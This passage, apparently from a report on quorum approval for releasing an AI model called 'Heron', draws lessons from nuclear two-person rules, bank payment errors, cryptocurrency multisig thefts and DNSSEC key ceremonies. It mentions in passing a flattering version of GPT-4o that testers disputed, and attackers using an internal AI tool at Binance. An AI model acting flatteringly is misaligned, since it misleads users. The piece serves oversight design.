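Under Optimism's *Security Council Safe*, anyone can ask the system to remove a council member who has not signed or otherwise shown activity within a set period. The system then resets the signing threshold to 75% of the remaining members, rounded up, which is 9 for 12 members and 8 for 10. If too few members remain, control passes to an entity chosen in advance. If Heron chose its chief executive for that role, the chief executive would have an incentive to let the council shrink, so the board would be a safer choice.

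Staggered terms make it harder to replace everyone at once. Arbitrum's *AIP 6* sets out elections every six months for one group of council members at a time. A fixed end date for the whole arrangement makes a safeguard easier to remove, because it lapses if nobody renews it. The security council of ENS, a naming service for Ethereum accounts, had a veto that was due to expire on 24 July 2026. *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, by avsa.eth, proposed extending it for two years, but the proposal failed. If safety's veto over Heron had an end date, an executive who disliked it could wait for it to expire.

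## What does nuclear weapons practice show about two-person rules?

The best-known two-person rule is the one the US armed forces use for nuclear weapons. They have published detailed instructions for it, and investigators have examined several occasions when people skipped the checks. The rule covers handling and launching the weapons but not the decision to use them, which the president can make alone.

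### What the second person must be able to do

*Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets out the U.S. Air Force's two-person concept, which requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or a critical part of one. Each must know the task well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong, and must step in to stop it and then report it. Someone without that knowledge does not count towards the two and may enter only with an escort of two people who have it.

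A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has an opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happens. The Air Force also forbids some pairings that would weaken the check. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and the guards who control the entrance to a restricted area can't pair with someone inside it.

Launch codes have extra protection because two people can collude. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) prohibits any individual, courier team or installation team from having access at one time to everything needed to enable or launch a weapon.

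Heron's rule of one signature each from research, safety and security would not meet the Air Force's standard, because the signers cover different subjects and each may be the only one who could catch an error in their own subject. If the safety team misreads a test of whether Heron can help make a biological weapon, the head of security probably won't notice. The company could fix this by having both the head of safety and the deputy review the test results, even though the gate needs only one of their signatures.

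### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The Minuteman III is the missile that the United States keeps in underground silos. Two officers at a time staff each of the launch control centres that command the silos. The details have changed since the Cold War, but a launch works roughly like this:

1. A coded order arrives. Both officers open a locked box of authentication codes and must agree that the order is genuine, as the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle* describes.
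2. The crew enters an unlock code that came with the order. This enables the missile, which an officer quoted by Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, compares to cocking a pistol.
3. The officers turn their launch keys at the same moment. In the older equipment described in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the keys are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both. Together the two officers have now cast one launch vote.
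4. A second crew, in another launch centre or an aircraft, casts another vote, and the missile launches.

A normal launch therefore takes at least four people in two places. An officer told Wiese that one crew can't launch by itself, but the U.S. Air Force safety rules suggest that it might be able to. A launch command from one crew starts a timer, which must run for at least 30 minutes so that other centres have time to notice and cancel the command. The timer would serve little purpose if a single crew's command could never take effect. It seems that a lone crew could launch if no other centre responded, presumably so that the last crew to survive an attack could still retaliate.

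The safety rules make that silence unlikely in peacetime. At least two centres must be able to monitor each silo and cancel a launch there, and any crew that sees an unauthorised command must start cancelling it immediately. If only one centre can still monitor and cancel, its launch panel must normally hold only the code for cancelling, or someone must lock the missile's safety switch by hand, so that the weakened system can stop a launch but not start one.

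A single centre has no permanent veto, however. According to Wiese, several centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

### Locks, and the dispute over the zeros

A written rule works only while the people present obey it. In the early 1960s the United States had nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some assigned to allied forces. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone mentally disturbed might try to fire one. President John F. Kennedy stopped sending weapons until there were plans to fit them with locks.

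These locks, called Permissive Action Links (PALs), keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying such devices for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands. Two guards who conspire to use a weapon can defeat a two-person rule, but they still can't get past the lock without a code from someone elsewhere.

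A lock is useless if the people guarding the weapon already have the code, and this may have been the case at the Minuteman silos for years. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on Minuteman until officials had studied whether the locks were feasible. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, later said that the launch centres had a panel for an unlock code, but that crews kept it set to 00000000 until 1977.

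The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force manuals. The 1973 edition told crews to keep the switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and its launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. The 1978 edition added that step. Blair also quoted an official history from 1977, in which the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missiles, described its plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead.

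The manuals strongly support Blair's account, although the 1973 instruction describes normal conditions, not a launch. The Air Force's denial could be narrowly true if the Air Force did not regard the zeros as a code. The official history matters more to the missiles' security than the digits do, because if the enabling code was inside the launch centre, it did not stop the crew from launching, whatever the code was. An AI company would make the same mistake if it encrypted Heron's weights and stored the decryption key on the same server.

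Safety was only part of the reason for the change in 1977. The Strategic Air Command also wanted to save money by using fewer crews, and Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* reports that the command cut the number of crew members by a third. To make this work, the command let one officer sleep during a shift, so it needed a technical safeguard against the officer who was awake. Blair writes that crews had already been sleeping on duty in breach of the two-person rule.

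Current rules still let one officer sleep, but both must be awake if the centre's blast door is unsecured. In 2013 crews at two bases deliberately left the door open while one officer slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*.

### Many people to launch, one to decide

The crews check that an order is genuine but don't judge whether it is wise. The president can order a nuclear strike without the agreement of military advisers or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Advisers may object, but they must then pass on the order and carry it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the written policy to 1948 and notes that it rests largely on tradition.

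The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that the US launch system is built for speed, so that the country can respond to an incoming attack. Service members could refuse an illegal order to launch, but they must carry out every legal one, even if they think it is a terrible idea. Past reforms were meant to prevent launches that the president had not ordered, while today's proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

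An AI company that copied this arrangement would require several engineers to put Heron into service but let the chief executive order it alone. That would protect against a rogue engineer or a stolen account, but not against a reckless chief executive. Heron's quorum is also meant to cover the decision itself, and the American nuclear system has no equivalent check.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

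On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana carrying six nuclear warheads that its crew did not know about. It was supposed to carry twelve cruise missiles without warheads, on two racks of six, but the missiles on one rack still had theirs.

The error began in a weekly schedule at Minot. Several supervisors signed its cover sheet without reviewing the whole schedule, according to Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*. Someone then replaced one pylon with another and left no record of approving the change. Technicians prepared the replacement, but the slides supervisors used in meetings still listed the original. A week later, an officer approved slides that sent the original pylon to the aircraft.

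On the morning of the move, a colleague from the maintenance workshop phoned to warn that the pylon had never been through the workshop. The supervisor who took the call checked another schedule and the notes on a whiteboard, then let the move continue. Someone had copied the whiteboard notes from a meeting that used the faulty slides, so they were not an independent check.

Four groups should still have caught the mistake. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that all four failed to follow the procedure for checking what the missiles carried:

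- The crew that opened the storage building should have inspected every missile inside, which takes about 45 minutes. Raaberg found that the pylon left the building after 22 minutes.
- The towing crew took the pylon away without checking it.
- The crew chief accepted it at the aircraft without checking it.
- The bomber's navigator looked at only one missile, and it was on the other pylon.

The controller who authorised the move could also have checked a database, which correctly showed that the pylon still had its warheads. After the flight, the missiles sat unnoticed at Barksdale for nine hours until a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

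The four groups' mistakes were not independent. Everyone at Minot believed that the missiles carried no warheads, so nobody expected a check to find anything. Each group could also assume that another had looked, an effect that the political scientist Scott Sagan has studied in his work on redundancy. Raaberg summarized the failure as "too much trust and no verification". If the groups' mistakes had been independent and each group missed such an error one time in ten, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 times.

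The Board also found that crews had gradually adopted shortcuts, such as hooking up the towing vehicle while the first inspection was still under way. Some thought "verify" did not mean physically looking at the missile. Each group had once signed a form with the weapons' serial numbers when it took custody, but the Air Force had dropped this requirement for bomber weapons. The Board recommended bringing it back.

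Minot therefore had a form of multi-signature approval, and it failed because people signed a cover sheet. More signatures on that sheet would not have helped. Signing for a serial number by mistake is harder, and the hashes in Heron's manifest serve the same purpose as serial numbers. Heron's verifier also improves on Minot's database because nobody has to remember to consult it.

### Cheating among the launch officers

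A two-person rule relies on each person being willing to report the other. In 2014 the Air Force revealed that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to job-knowledge tests. Investigators had found test material on officers' phones while looking into possible drug offences, according to *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014). The case eventually involved about half the launch officers at the base.

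Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that the investigation found 79 officers at fault. Of these, 71 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it but received none, and five had known about the cheating and not reported it. The Air Force had certified its launch officers as reliable, but certification did not make them report each other.

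Most of the missile officers who cheated did not need to cheat to pass. Jacobson (2014), in *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*, reports that the pass mark was 90% and that officers cheated to get perfect scores. The U.S. Air Force acknowledged at a briefing that commanders sometimes used the scores as the only basis for choosing whom to promote. According to the Observer-Reporter, the investigation also found that leaders had demanded high scores while tacitly accepting some rule-bending. Michigan Public (2014) reported that the Air Force had since made the tests pass-fail and stopped recording individual scores.

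Nobody at Malmstrom tried to launch a missile, and cheating on a test is much easier to excuse than helping with an unauthorised launch, but the case is still a warning about incentives. If all of Heron's signers get a bonus for releasing the model on time, each has a reason to overlook a colleague's careless approval. The company should not tie signers' pay or promotion to whether they approve.

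### What carries over to AI models

Placing two keys twelve feet apart stops one person from turning both, but physical distance doesn't protect laptops in the same way, because one intruder could control two of them on different continents. Heron's signers therefore need separation between their devices and accounts.

Vetting needs more care. The Air Force's reliability programme monitors whether people with access to nuclear weapons are mentally, physically and personally fit for the work. According to Wiese, it screens out both people who might launch without an order and people who might hesitate to follow one. An AI company could reasonably check its signers for criminal ties or heavy debts, but if it also screened for obedience, it would remove the people most likely to refuse a dangerous release.

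Drills may be the most useful practice to copy. Missile crews rehearse in a simulator every month, whereas an AI company's signers may approve only a few major releases a year. The company could occasionally send them a manifest with a planted error, such as the wrong checkpoint or a missing safety test, and see who signs. The verifier would have to reject these manifests automatically, even if enough people signed them.

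The record at Minot suggests that such tests should come without warning. The bomber wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, and Raaberg saw no sign in them of what was about to go wrong. But in June 2007 an unannounced test caught a two-person crew making mistakes in the procedures for entering the storage buildings and checking missiles. One of the two was on the team that moved the wrong pylon two months later.

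Nuclear practice is a much weaker guide to the decision itself. When a launch order arrives, the officers check whether the codes match, and two competent officers should reach the same answer. Heron's signers have to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Experts can disagree about both, as OpenAI's testers and managers did over the flattering version of GPT-4o. We can't tell from the missile crews' record whether three people make these judgements better than one.

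The signers also have more time than a president, who may have only minutes to respond to an incoming attack. A company can usually delay a model's release for a week while someone repeats a test. This removes the main argument for giving the decision to one person.

Neither a launched missile nor a published model can be called back, so in both cases the checks have to come before launch or release. But a warhead in storage or on an aircraft is a single object with a serial number. When the crew at Barksdale found the six warheads, the Air Force could put them back under guard. If someone had published Heron's weights by mistake, even a careful check nine hours later would have been too late to recover the copies people had already downloaded.

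## What do payment approvals and shared cryptocurrency wallets show?

Banks and cryptocurrency firms approve valuable transfers constantly, so they have had many more chances than the armed forces to see approvals go wrong. In several of their largest losses, the system received the required number of approvals but carried out an action that none of the approvers intended.

### One person enters, another approves

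In a banking practice called maker-checker, one employee, the maker, enters a payment, and a different employee, the checker, must approve it before the money leaves. The checker is supposed to compare the entry with the original instruction, not just confirm that the form is filled in. Many banks add a third person for large sums.

Three people approved the payment that Citibank made for the cosmetics company Revlon on 11 August 2020. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank was supposed to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring of $1.8 billion in loans, most of which were not due for another three years. Citibank's software, Flexcube, had no simple way to send only the interest. Staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the loan in full, then divert the principal to an internal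 Citibank account.

According to the court record, diverting the principal to an internal account required filling in three fields, labelled PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The maker filled in only the first. The screen clearly showed "PRINCIPAL" directed to an internal account, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The checker and the Citibank manager who gave final approval both thought that filling in that field was enough. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount, and the approvers expected the interest to leave. Citibank sent out roughly $900 million and discovered the mistake the next day.

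Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. A federal judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022, and Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). The litigation produced no public evidence that any particular change to the software or the approval process prevents such errors.

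A fourth approver with the same screen and the same belief about the PRINCIPAL field would probably have approved the payment too. A much simpler check, comparing the outgoing total with the $7.8 million that the bank meant to send, might have worked better. The total was more than 100 times that amount, and anyone who saw the two numbers side by side would have stopped the payment.

### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

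Maker-checker also depends on the maker and the checker being who they appear to be. Thieves exploited this at Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. Banks send each other payment instructions over a messaging network called SWIFT, and the thieves used it to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out Bangladesh's money. They had been inside the Bangladeshi bank's systems for nearly a year, according to ISACA's *SWIFT’s Customer Security Program*. According to PwC's *SWIFT Customer Security Programme*, the fraudulent instructions totaled $951 million, and the New York Fed processed $101 million of that. Bangladesh lost $81 million.

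Out-Law reported that, according to SWIFT, attackers in this and similar cases had broken into banks' own systems and obtained valid operator credentials. Software identifies a maker and a checker by their credentials, so a thief who steals both sets can act as both. SWIFT also acknowledged that the hackers had altered its software on the bank's computers. Staff therefore could not rely on those computers for an accurate record of what the bank had sent.

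SWIFT's response went well beyond adding approvers. Treasury Management International's *SWIFT CEO reveals Customer Security Programme at Industry Conference* (2016) describes plans to share information about attacks, set stricter security requirements for banks' own systems, and help banks spot unusual payments. The resulting rules had 16 mandatory and 11 voluntary controls, according to Euromoney's *Swift measures highlight external bank cyber vulnerabilities*. They took effect in January 2018 for about 11,000 members. SC Media's *SWIFT framework took effect Jan. 1* reports that members can see whether another bank complies, which gives each bank a commercial reason to comply.

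There is little evidence that this works. IBTimes UK's *Swift says more cyber thefts took place post Bangladesh Bank heist* reports further successful thefts from member banks in mid-2016, but those came before the rules took effect. According to Brusnahan, SWIFT claimed three years after the Bangladesh Bank theft that its work with security companies had helped it identify targeted institutions quickly. That is SWIFT's own assessment, and it concerns finding attacks more than preventing them. Banks also attest to their own compliance.

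In the Bangladesh case, the largest saving came from the New York Fed, which received the instructions and did not process about $850 million of them. Similarly, if a promotion has valid signatures but looks odd, for example because all three arrived within a minute of each other at 3 a.m., Heron's verifier could hold it until someone phones the signers.

### How a shared wallet works

Anyone who holds the private key to an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. A multi-signature wallet requires several keys. On Ethereum it is usually a smart contract, a small program that the network stores and runs. The contract holds the money, a list of its owners' keys and the number of signatures it needs. A payment works like this:

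1. One owner proposes a transaction.
2. The other owners look at it in their wallet software, and each signs a hash of its contents.
3. Someone submits the signatures to the contract.
4. The contract counts them and, if there are enough, carries out the transaction.

Heron's verifier does much the same job, but no bank can reverse a mistaken transaction from a wallet. Some transactions replace the contract's code or change its owners instead of moving money, so a person who signs one by mistake can give away everything in the wallet.

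Thieves steal the most when they gain this kind of authority. Blockaid found that misuse of privileged keys accounted for about $790 million of the $1.1 billion stolen in the first half of 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*. Code flaws caused nearly four out of five incidents but a much smaller share of the losses.

### Concentrated keys and stale permissions: Ronin

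Ronin is a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, withdrawals from its main store of deposits needed approval from five of nine validators, which are computers that check transactions. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users in November 2021, so the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game, let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee and gained access to the company's four validators. They then used the old permission to get the fifth approval, the Axie DAO's signature.

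The attackers took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million tokens pegged to the dollar, together worth over $600 million. Withdrawals required five of nine signatures, but the attackers could get all five by breaking into one company. Fortune (2022) reported that nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't. Ronin admits that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

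Sky Mavis said it would require eight of nine approvals. If it had kept its four keys, an attacker who controlled them would have needed four more keys from other people instead of one. But any two absent validators would have blocked every withdrawal, so the company also had to add validators. It soon had 11, planned to reach 21 within three months, and eventually aimed for more than 100. New validators help only if different organisations control them. Sky Mavis also planned to require human involvement in very large withdrawals, and it commissioned two external audits before reopening the service in June 2022, according to Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security*.

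In August 2024, a faulty software upgrade effectively reduced the number of approvals needed for a withdrawal to zero. Outsiders took about $12 million, which they later returned. A cap on withdrawal size kept the loss from being far larger, but the extra validators made no difference because the software was no longer counting their approvals.

Heron's company should therefore record who can use each key, including anyone who can reset it or sign on its owner's behalf. If a head of department lets someone else sign during a holiday, that permission should expire automatically on a fixed date.

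### Blind signing: Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept some of its customers' ether in a cold wallet (a wallet whose keys stay offline). It managed the wallet through Safe{Wallet}, a popular service for multi-signature wallets. On 21 February 2025 Bybit's signers approved a request that looked like a routine internal transfer but gave attackers control of the wallet's contract, as the security firm NCC Group explains. The attackers took about $1.5 billion.

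In *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published the same day, Trail of Bits suspected that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. An interim report by the security firm Sygnia later traced the theft instead to a computer belonging to one of Safe's developers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). From there the attackers altered the web page on which Bybit's signers viewed transactions. The page worked normally until Bybit was about to make a transfer. According to Bybit, a second firm, Verichains, reached the same conclusion, and neither firm found any sign of an intrusion into Bybit's own systems.

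The signers and their keys were genuine, so the contract accepted the signatures. Ten more signers looking at the same page would have seen the same false transfer. Citibank's approvers had the same problem without an attacker, because they relied on a screen that did not make clear what their approval would do.

Safe rebuilt and reconfigured its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials, according to DL News. This should shut out the attackers who used that route, but it doesn't help signers detect the next false page. Software that looks for suspicious transactions may not detect such an attack either. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM says a transaction can look normal when the attacker has gained privileged access by deception.

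The theft from Drift in April 2026 shows that tricking signers still works. Drift ran on a different network, so the theft isn't evidence about whether Safe's repairs work. According to BlockSec, the attacker tricked two signers into giving away administrative control, then used it to loosen the platform's withdrawal limits and empty it. An AI company faces the same danger if a signer mistakes a change in the release rules for an ordinary release.

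### Shared software: Parity

A shared fault can also lock a system instead of opening it. In 2017 several hundred multi-signature wallets made by the company Parity relied on one shared contract for most of their code, which kept each wallet small and cheap to create. But Parity had left the shared contract without an owner. In November a user claimed ownership and then triggered a function that deleted the contract, apparently by accident.

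The deletion froze 587 wallets containing about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time. The owners still had their keys and could have collected every signature, but the code that counted signatures was gone. A proposal to restore the contract divided Ethereum's users and never took effect, so the ether is still frozen.

In March 2024 Ethereum changed its rules so that an established contract can no longer delete its own code. The change prevents a repeat of this accident, but not other faults in shared code.

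Heron's company would be in a similar position if a bug made its verifier reject every manifest. The existing model could keep running, but the company could not release a repaired one. It should keep a tested, independently written second verifier that applies the same quorum. The switch that takes Heron offline should not depend on either verifier.

### Signatures that nobody had to approve: Binance

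Attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026, and they didn't need its private keys to do it. Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports that Binance has seen no evidence that the attackers obtained the keys.

The money was in hot wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw at any time. A signing system checks each withdrawal request against the exchange's policies and then signs it without a person's approval, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* explains. The analytics firm TRM Labs concluded that this system had signed the attackers' transactions. The attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes.

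The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. The attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded an employee to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer. From there, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' devices. One of those devices was authorised to deploy software containers (packaged programs), and the attackers used it to run a program that began the theft. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, but North Korea denies it.

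Binance had split its keys using multi-party computation, the family of methods that includes threshold signatures. The split may well have protected the keys from theft, but it could not protect the money from anyone able to send the signing machines a request they would accept. It also slowed Binance's response, and the unauthorised transfers took nearly two hours to stop completely. Soha's *Vụ việc mất cắp 6,34 tỷ USD tại Binance* reports Binance's explanation that it had no single private key to revoke the attackers' authorisations at once.

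Binance says it has since closed the entry points, rebuilt or replaced the affected systems, tightened its controls on devices and expanded its automated detection of unusual behaviour. After about a month, it is too early to know whether these changes work. Cooperation with other companies helped, since Binance reports that about $2.85 billion has been frozen or intercepted. An AI company could not count on anything similar for published weights, because no one can freeze the copies.

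A cryptocurrency exchange has to automate withdrawals because customers make them constantly. An AI company releases new weights rarely enough for people to approve each release, so no automated signer should count towards Heron's quorum for new weights. The pressure to automate will be stronger for small, frequent changes, such as system prompt edits. The company could let software approve those within narrow limits and require people's signatures for the rest.

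### What a release signer should see

Suppose one of Heron's signers receives a request to sign the manifest's hash, along with a slide that reads "Heron 43: minor improvements, all tests passed". The slide is easy to read, but nothing connects it to the manifest. Someone could have prepared it for another checkpoint, or before a colleague weakened a filter. The signer can't know what they are approving, and neither can the other two signers if they have the same slide.

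An independent display would fix this by working from the manifest itself:

1. The signer's device downloads the manifest and the small files it lists, such as the system prompt, filter settings and test reports.
2. It computes their hashes and confirms that they match the manifest.
3. It compares everything with the version now in service and describes the differences in plain words.
4. It signs the hash that it has computed, not one that someone has sent.

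The result might look like this:

```
YOU ARE APPROVING: Heron 43, from INTERNAL USE to PUBLIC SERVICE
EFFECT:            anyone with an account can use this model
CAN WE UNDO IT?    yes, by restoring Heron 42
RULE APPLIED:      full release (research + safety + security)

WEIGHTS            new; same files that the evaluation team tested
SYSTEM PROMPT      2 lines changed                       [read]
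FILTERS            biology filter LESS STRICT than in 42 [read]
SAFETY TESTS       15 run, 2 from last time NOT REPEATED [read]
SIGNERS AND RULES  no change
```

The first lines give the effect of approving because Citibank's approvers and Bybit's signers were wrong about what their approvals would do. For a release of downloadable weights, signers would see on the third line that nobody can undo it. The last line would alert a signer to the kind of request that led Bybit and Drift to lose control of their systems.

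The approval rule needs to be in the manifest as well as on the screen. OpenZeppelin found a flaw in one system that let the person submitting a transaction choose the approval rule after others had signed. It recommends that signatures cover every setting that affects security. Otherwise, an engineer could collect two signatures for a small emergency change to Heron's filters, then present them under a weaker rule than the signers intended.

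The display must also be independent of the people and software preparing the release. If one team writes both the release tool and the display, one compromised computer could falsify both, as happened with Safe's web page. The safety and security teams could each use a display from a different developer. A small signing device can't hash hundreds of gigabytes of weights, so each team would also need its own machine to hash them and send the device a signed result.

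People may stop reading a screen they see often, which is a reason to show the changes first and leave out what is the same.

None of the remedies adopted after these thefts came with a measurement of how often a clearer display leads signers to refuse a bad request. Heron's company could measure this with little extra work by using its planted errors. It could send some signers a reassuring slide and a manifest for the wrong checkpoint, send others the same materials plus the independent display, and compare how many in each group sign.

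## What do key ceremonies show about lost keys and absent signers?

Most of the thefts from banks and cryptocurrency firms succeeded because attackers obtained approvals they should not have had. A quorum can also fail when honest signers lose their keys or can't get to where they have to use them. The best-documented examples come from key ceremonies, which are planned meetings where several people follow a script to create, use, copy or destroy an important key while witnesses watch.

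### The ceremony behind the internet's names

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that software can detect a forged address. Each signature depends on one from the level above, in a chain that begins at the root zone, the list at the top of the system.

Two kinds of key protect the root zone. The company Verisign signs the zone with a working key. IANA, the part of the nonprofit ICANN that manages the root, has a master key that signs the working keys. About four times a year, IANA holds a ceremony to sign the working keys for the next three months. Verisign prepares the file of keys a month or two beforehand, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

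The master key stays inside HSMs at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using it takes at least seven people from four roles:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers give access to the HSMs and to the deposit boxes that hold the material for activating them.
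3. Three of the site's seven crypto officers open their boxes with physical keys and take out what they need to activate an HSM.

The officers are volunteers from around the world. Every step follows a script, and anyone present can object. IANA streams the ceremony and publishes the video, the script and the software.

IANA chose these combinations so that the chance of finding enough people willing to collude is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of them are dishonest. The officers alone would not meet that target, since the binomial formula gives a 0.38% chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest. If there were only one administrator and one witness to recruit, requiring them and the safe controllers as well would reduce the chance to about one in 11 million. But this assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others'. If a common employer could make all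 the staff cooperate, the chance would rise back to the officers' 0.38%.

### Dual control, split knowledge and recovery

Dual control is another name for a two-person rule, and split knowledge means that no one person knows the whole key. A safe with two locks and a printed cryptographic key inside provides only dual control, because once two people have opened it, either can photograph the key. Payment-card industry standards require both dual control and split knowledge for the keys that protect PINs.

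To load such a key into a device, two custodians can each enter a component of the same length as the key. If the key is 1011 and the first component is a random 0110, the second is 1101. The device combines them by writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. A custodian who knows only one component learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely. Splitting the key's digits between the custodians would instead give each of them half the key. But if either component is lost, so is the key, unless there is a backup.

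Many commercial HSMs offer k-of-n authentication, in which the device performs a protected operation only after enough officers have presented smart cards or signed with their own keys. Depending on the product and its settings, this check may apply only to administrative changes, or it may unlock the device for a whole session without the officers approving any particular file. At the DNS ceremony, the officers activate the HSM and everyone then has to watch what it signs. Heron's signers avoid this problem because each signature covers one manifest.

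HSMs can fail, so IANA keeps encrypted copies of the master key. Seven other people hold recovery shares, and any five of them can rebuild the key that decrypts the copies. Reaching the copies also takes an administrator, a witness and a safe controller. Recovery still works if two shares are lost. The five-share requirement is stricter than the rule for ordinary use, probably because anyone who rebuilt the master key could load it into another device away from the cameras.

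### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in California were upgrading the lock on a safe when it jammed. Davies (2020), the head of IANA, describes the incident in *Root KSK Management in 2020*. The lock indicated that the combination was right, but the bolt did not move. Staff had to consider whether a colleague had got the combination wrong, which had happened before. They also worried that the officers would have to fly home before anyone could open the safe.

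A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and triggered the lock's defences against tampering. IANA held the ceremony four days late, the first postponement in ten years according to Davies's notice *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). The delay did no harm because the ceremony was for keys that Verisign would not need until April. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to Virginia, where it had a complete replica of the site.

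Drilling probably weakened security very little. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) reports that staff took shifts to guard the site. A thief would need many hours of noisy work to drill in the same way. Davies says the system is mainly designed to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace a master key if it knows that someone has reached it. Heron's company could also replace a stolen signing key if it noticed the theft before anyone used the key.

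The repair was badly timed, and an AI company could easily make the same mistake. Engineers should not upgrade the signing equipment on the day before a release, when they have no time to recover from a fault.

### Officers who could not travel

By April 2020 the pandemic had made it hard for the officers to reach either site. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options:

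- Hold the ceremony in Virginia as planned, with at least three officers.
- Find a date when all three of that site's US-based officers could attend, with nobody to spare.
- Hold it in California with local staff and no officers in the room.
- Stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to turn off DNSSEC checks.

Without a ceremony, the checks would have started failing in July, and many internet users would have been unable to reach websites. ICANN chose the staff-only ceremony. Seven people carried it out in person on 23 April and the others took part remotely, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*.

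Four officers had wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to four staff members. Only three of the four keys were needed. The bags stayed shut until the ceremony, where the officers could see the condition of their keys over video. They could raise objections on a private channel, and the auditor also watched online.

The bags made it harder to copy a key in secret, but sending the keys away took power from the officers. An officer in the room can refuse to open the box, but one watching from Uruguay can only object while someone in California turns the key. During the ceremony, the three-officer rule therefore depended on ICANN's staff respecting objections. ICANN's board acknowledged that the arrangement might weaken trust, and relied on the audit, live stream and published recordings to limit the damage.

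ICANN also signed nine months of working keys instead of three, then stored the extra signatures and released them one quarter at a time. This removed the need for another ceremony in 2020, but it meant the officers approved the extra signatures long before ICANN used them. If someone had stolen one of those working keys in the meantime, the officers could no longer have refused to sign it.

In December 2020 the board extended the workaround beyond the first emergency. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies* (2020) describes the feedback on its first use as universally positive. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists another nine-month signing in February 2021 and no further ceremony until October. An AI company that relaxes its quorum in a crisis should set a date when the normal rule returns, and require the full quorum to approve any extension.

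ICANN had a strong reason to relax its rule, because failing to sign would have broken part of the internet, but Heron's company can usually keep the current model running until the signers return. The company also has to distinguish absence from refusal. The DNS officers wanted the ceremony to happen and sent their keys voluntarily, while a head of safety who doesn't sign may be objecting to the release. If the company could treat silence as absence and let an obedient colleague sign instead, it could override any objection. Appointing a deputy avoids this only if the deputy is equally free to refuse.

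### An election that nobody could count

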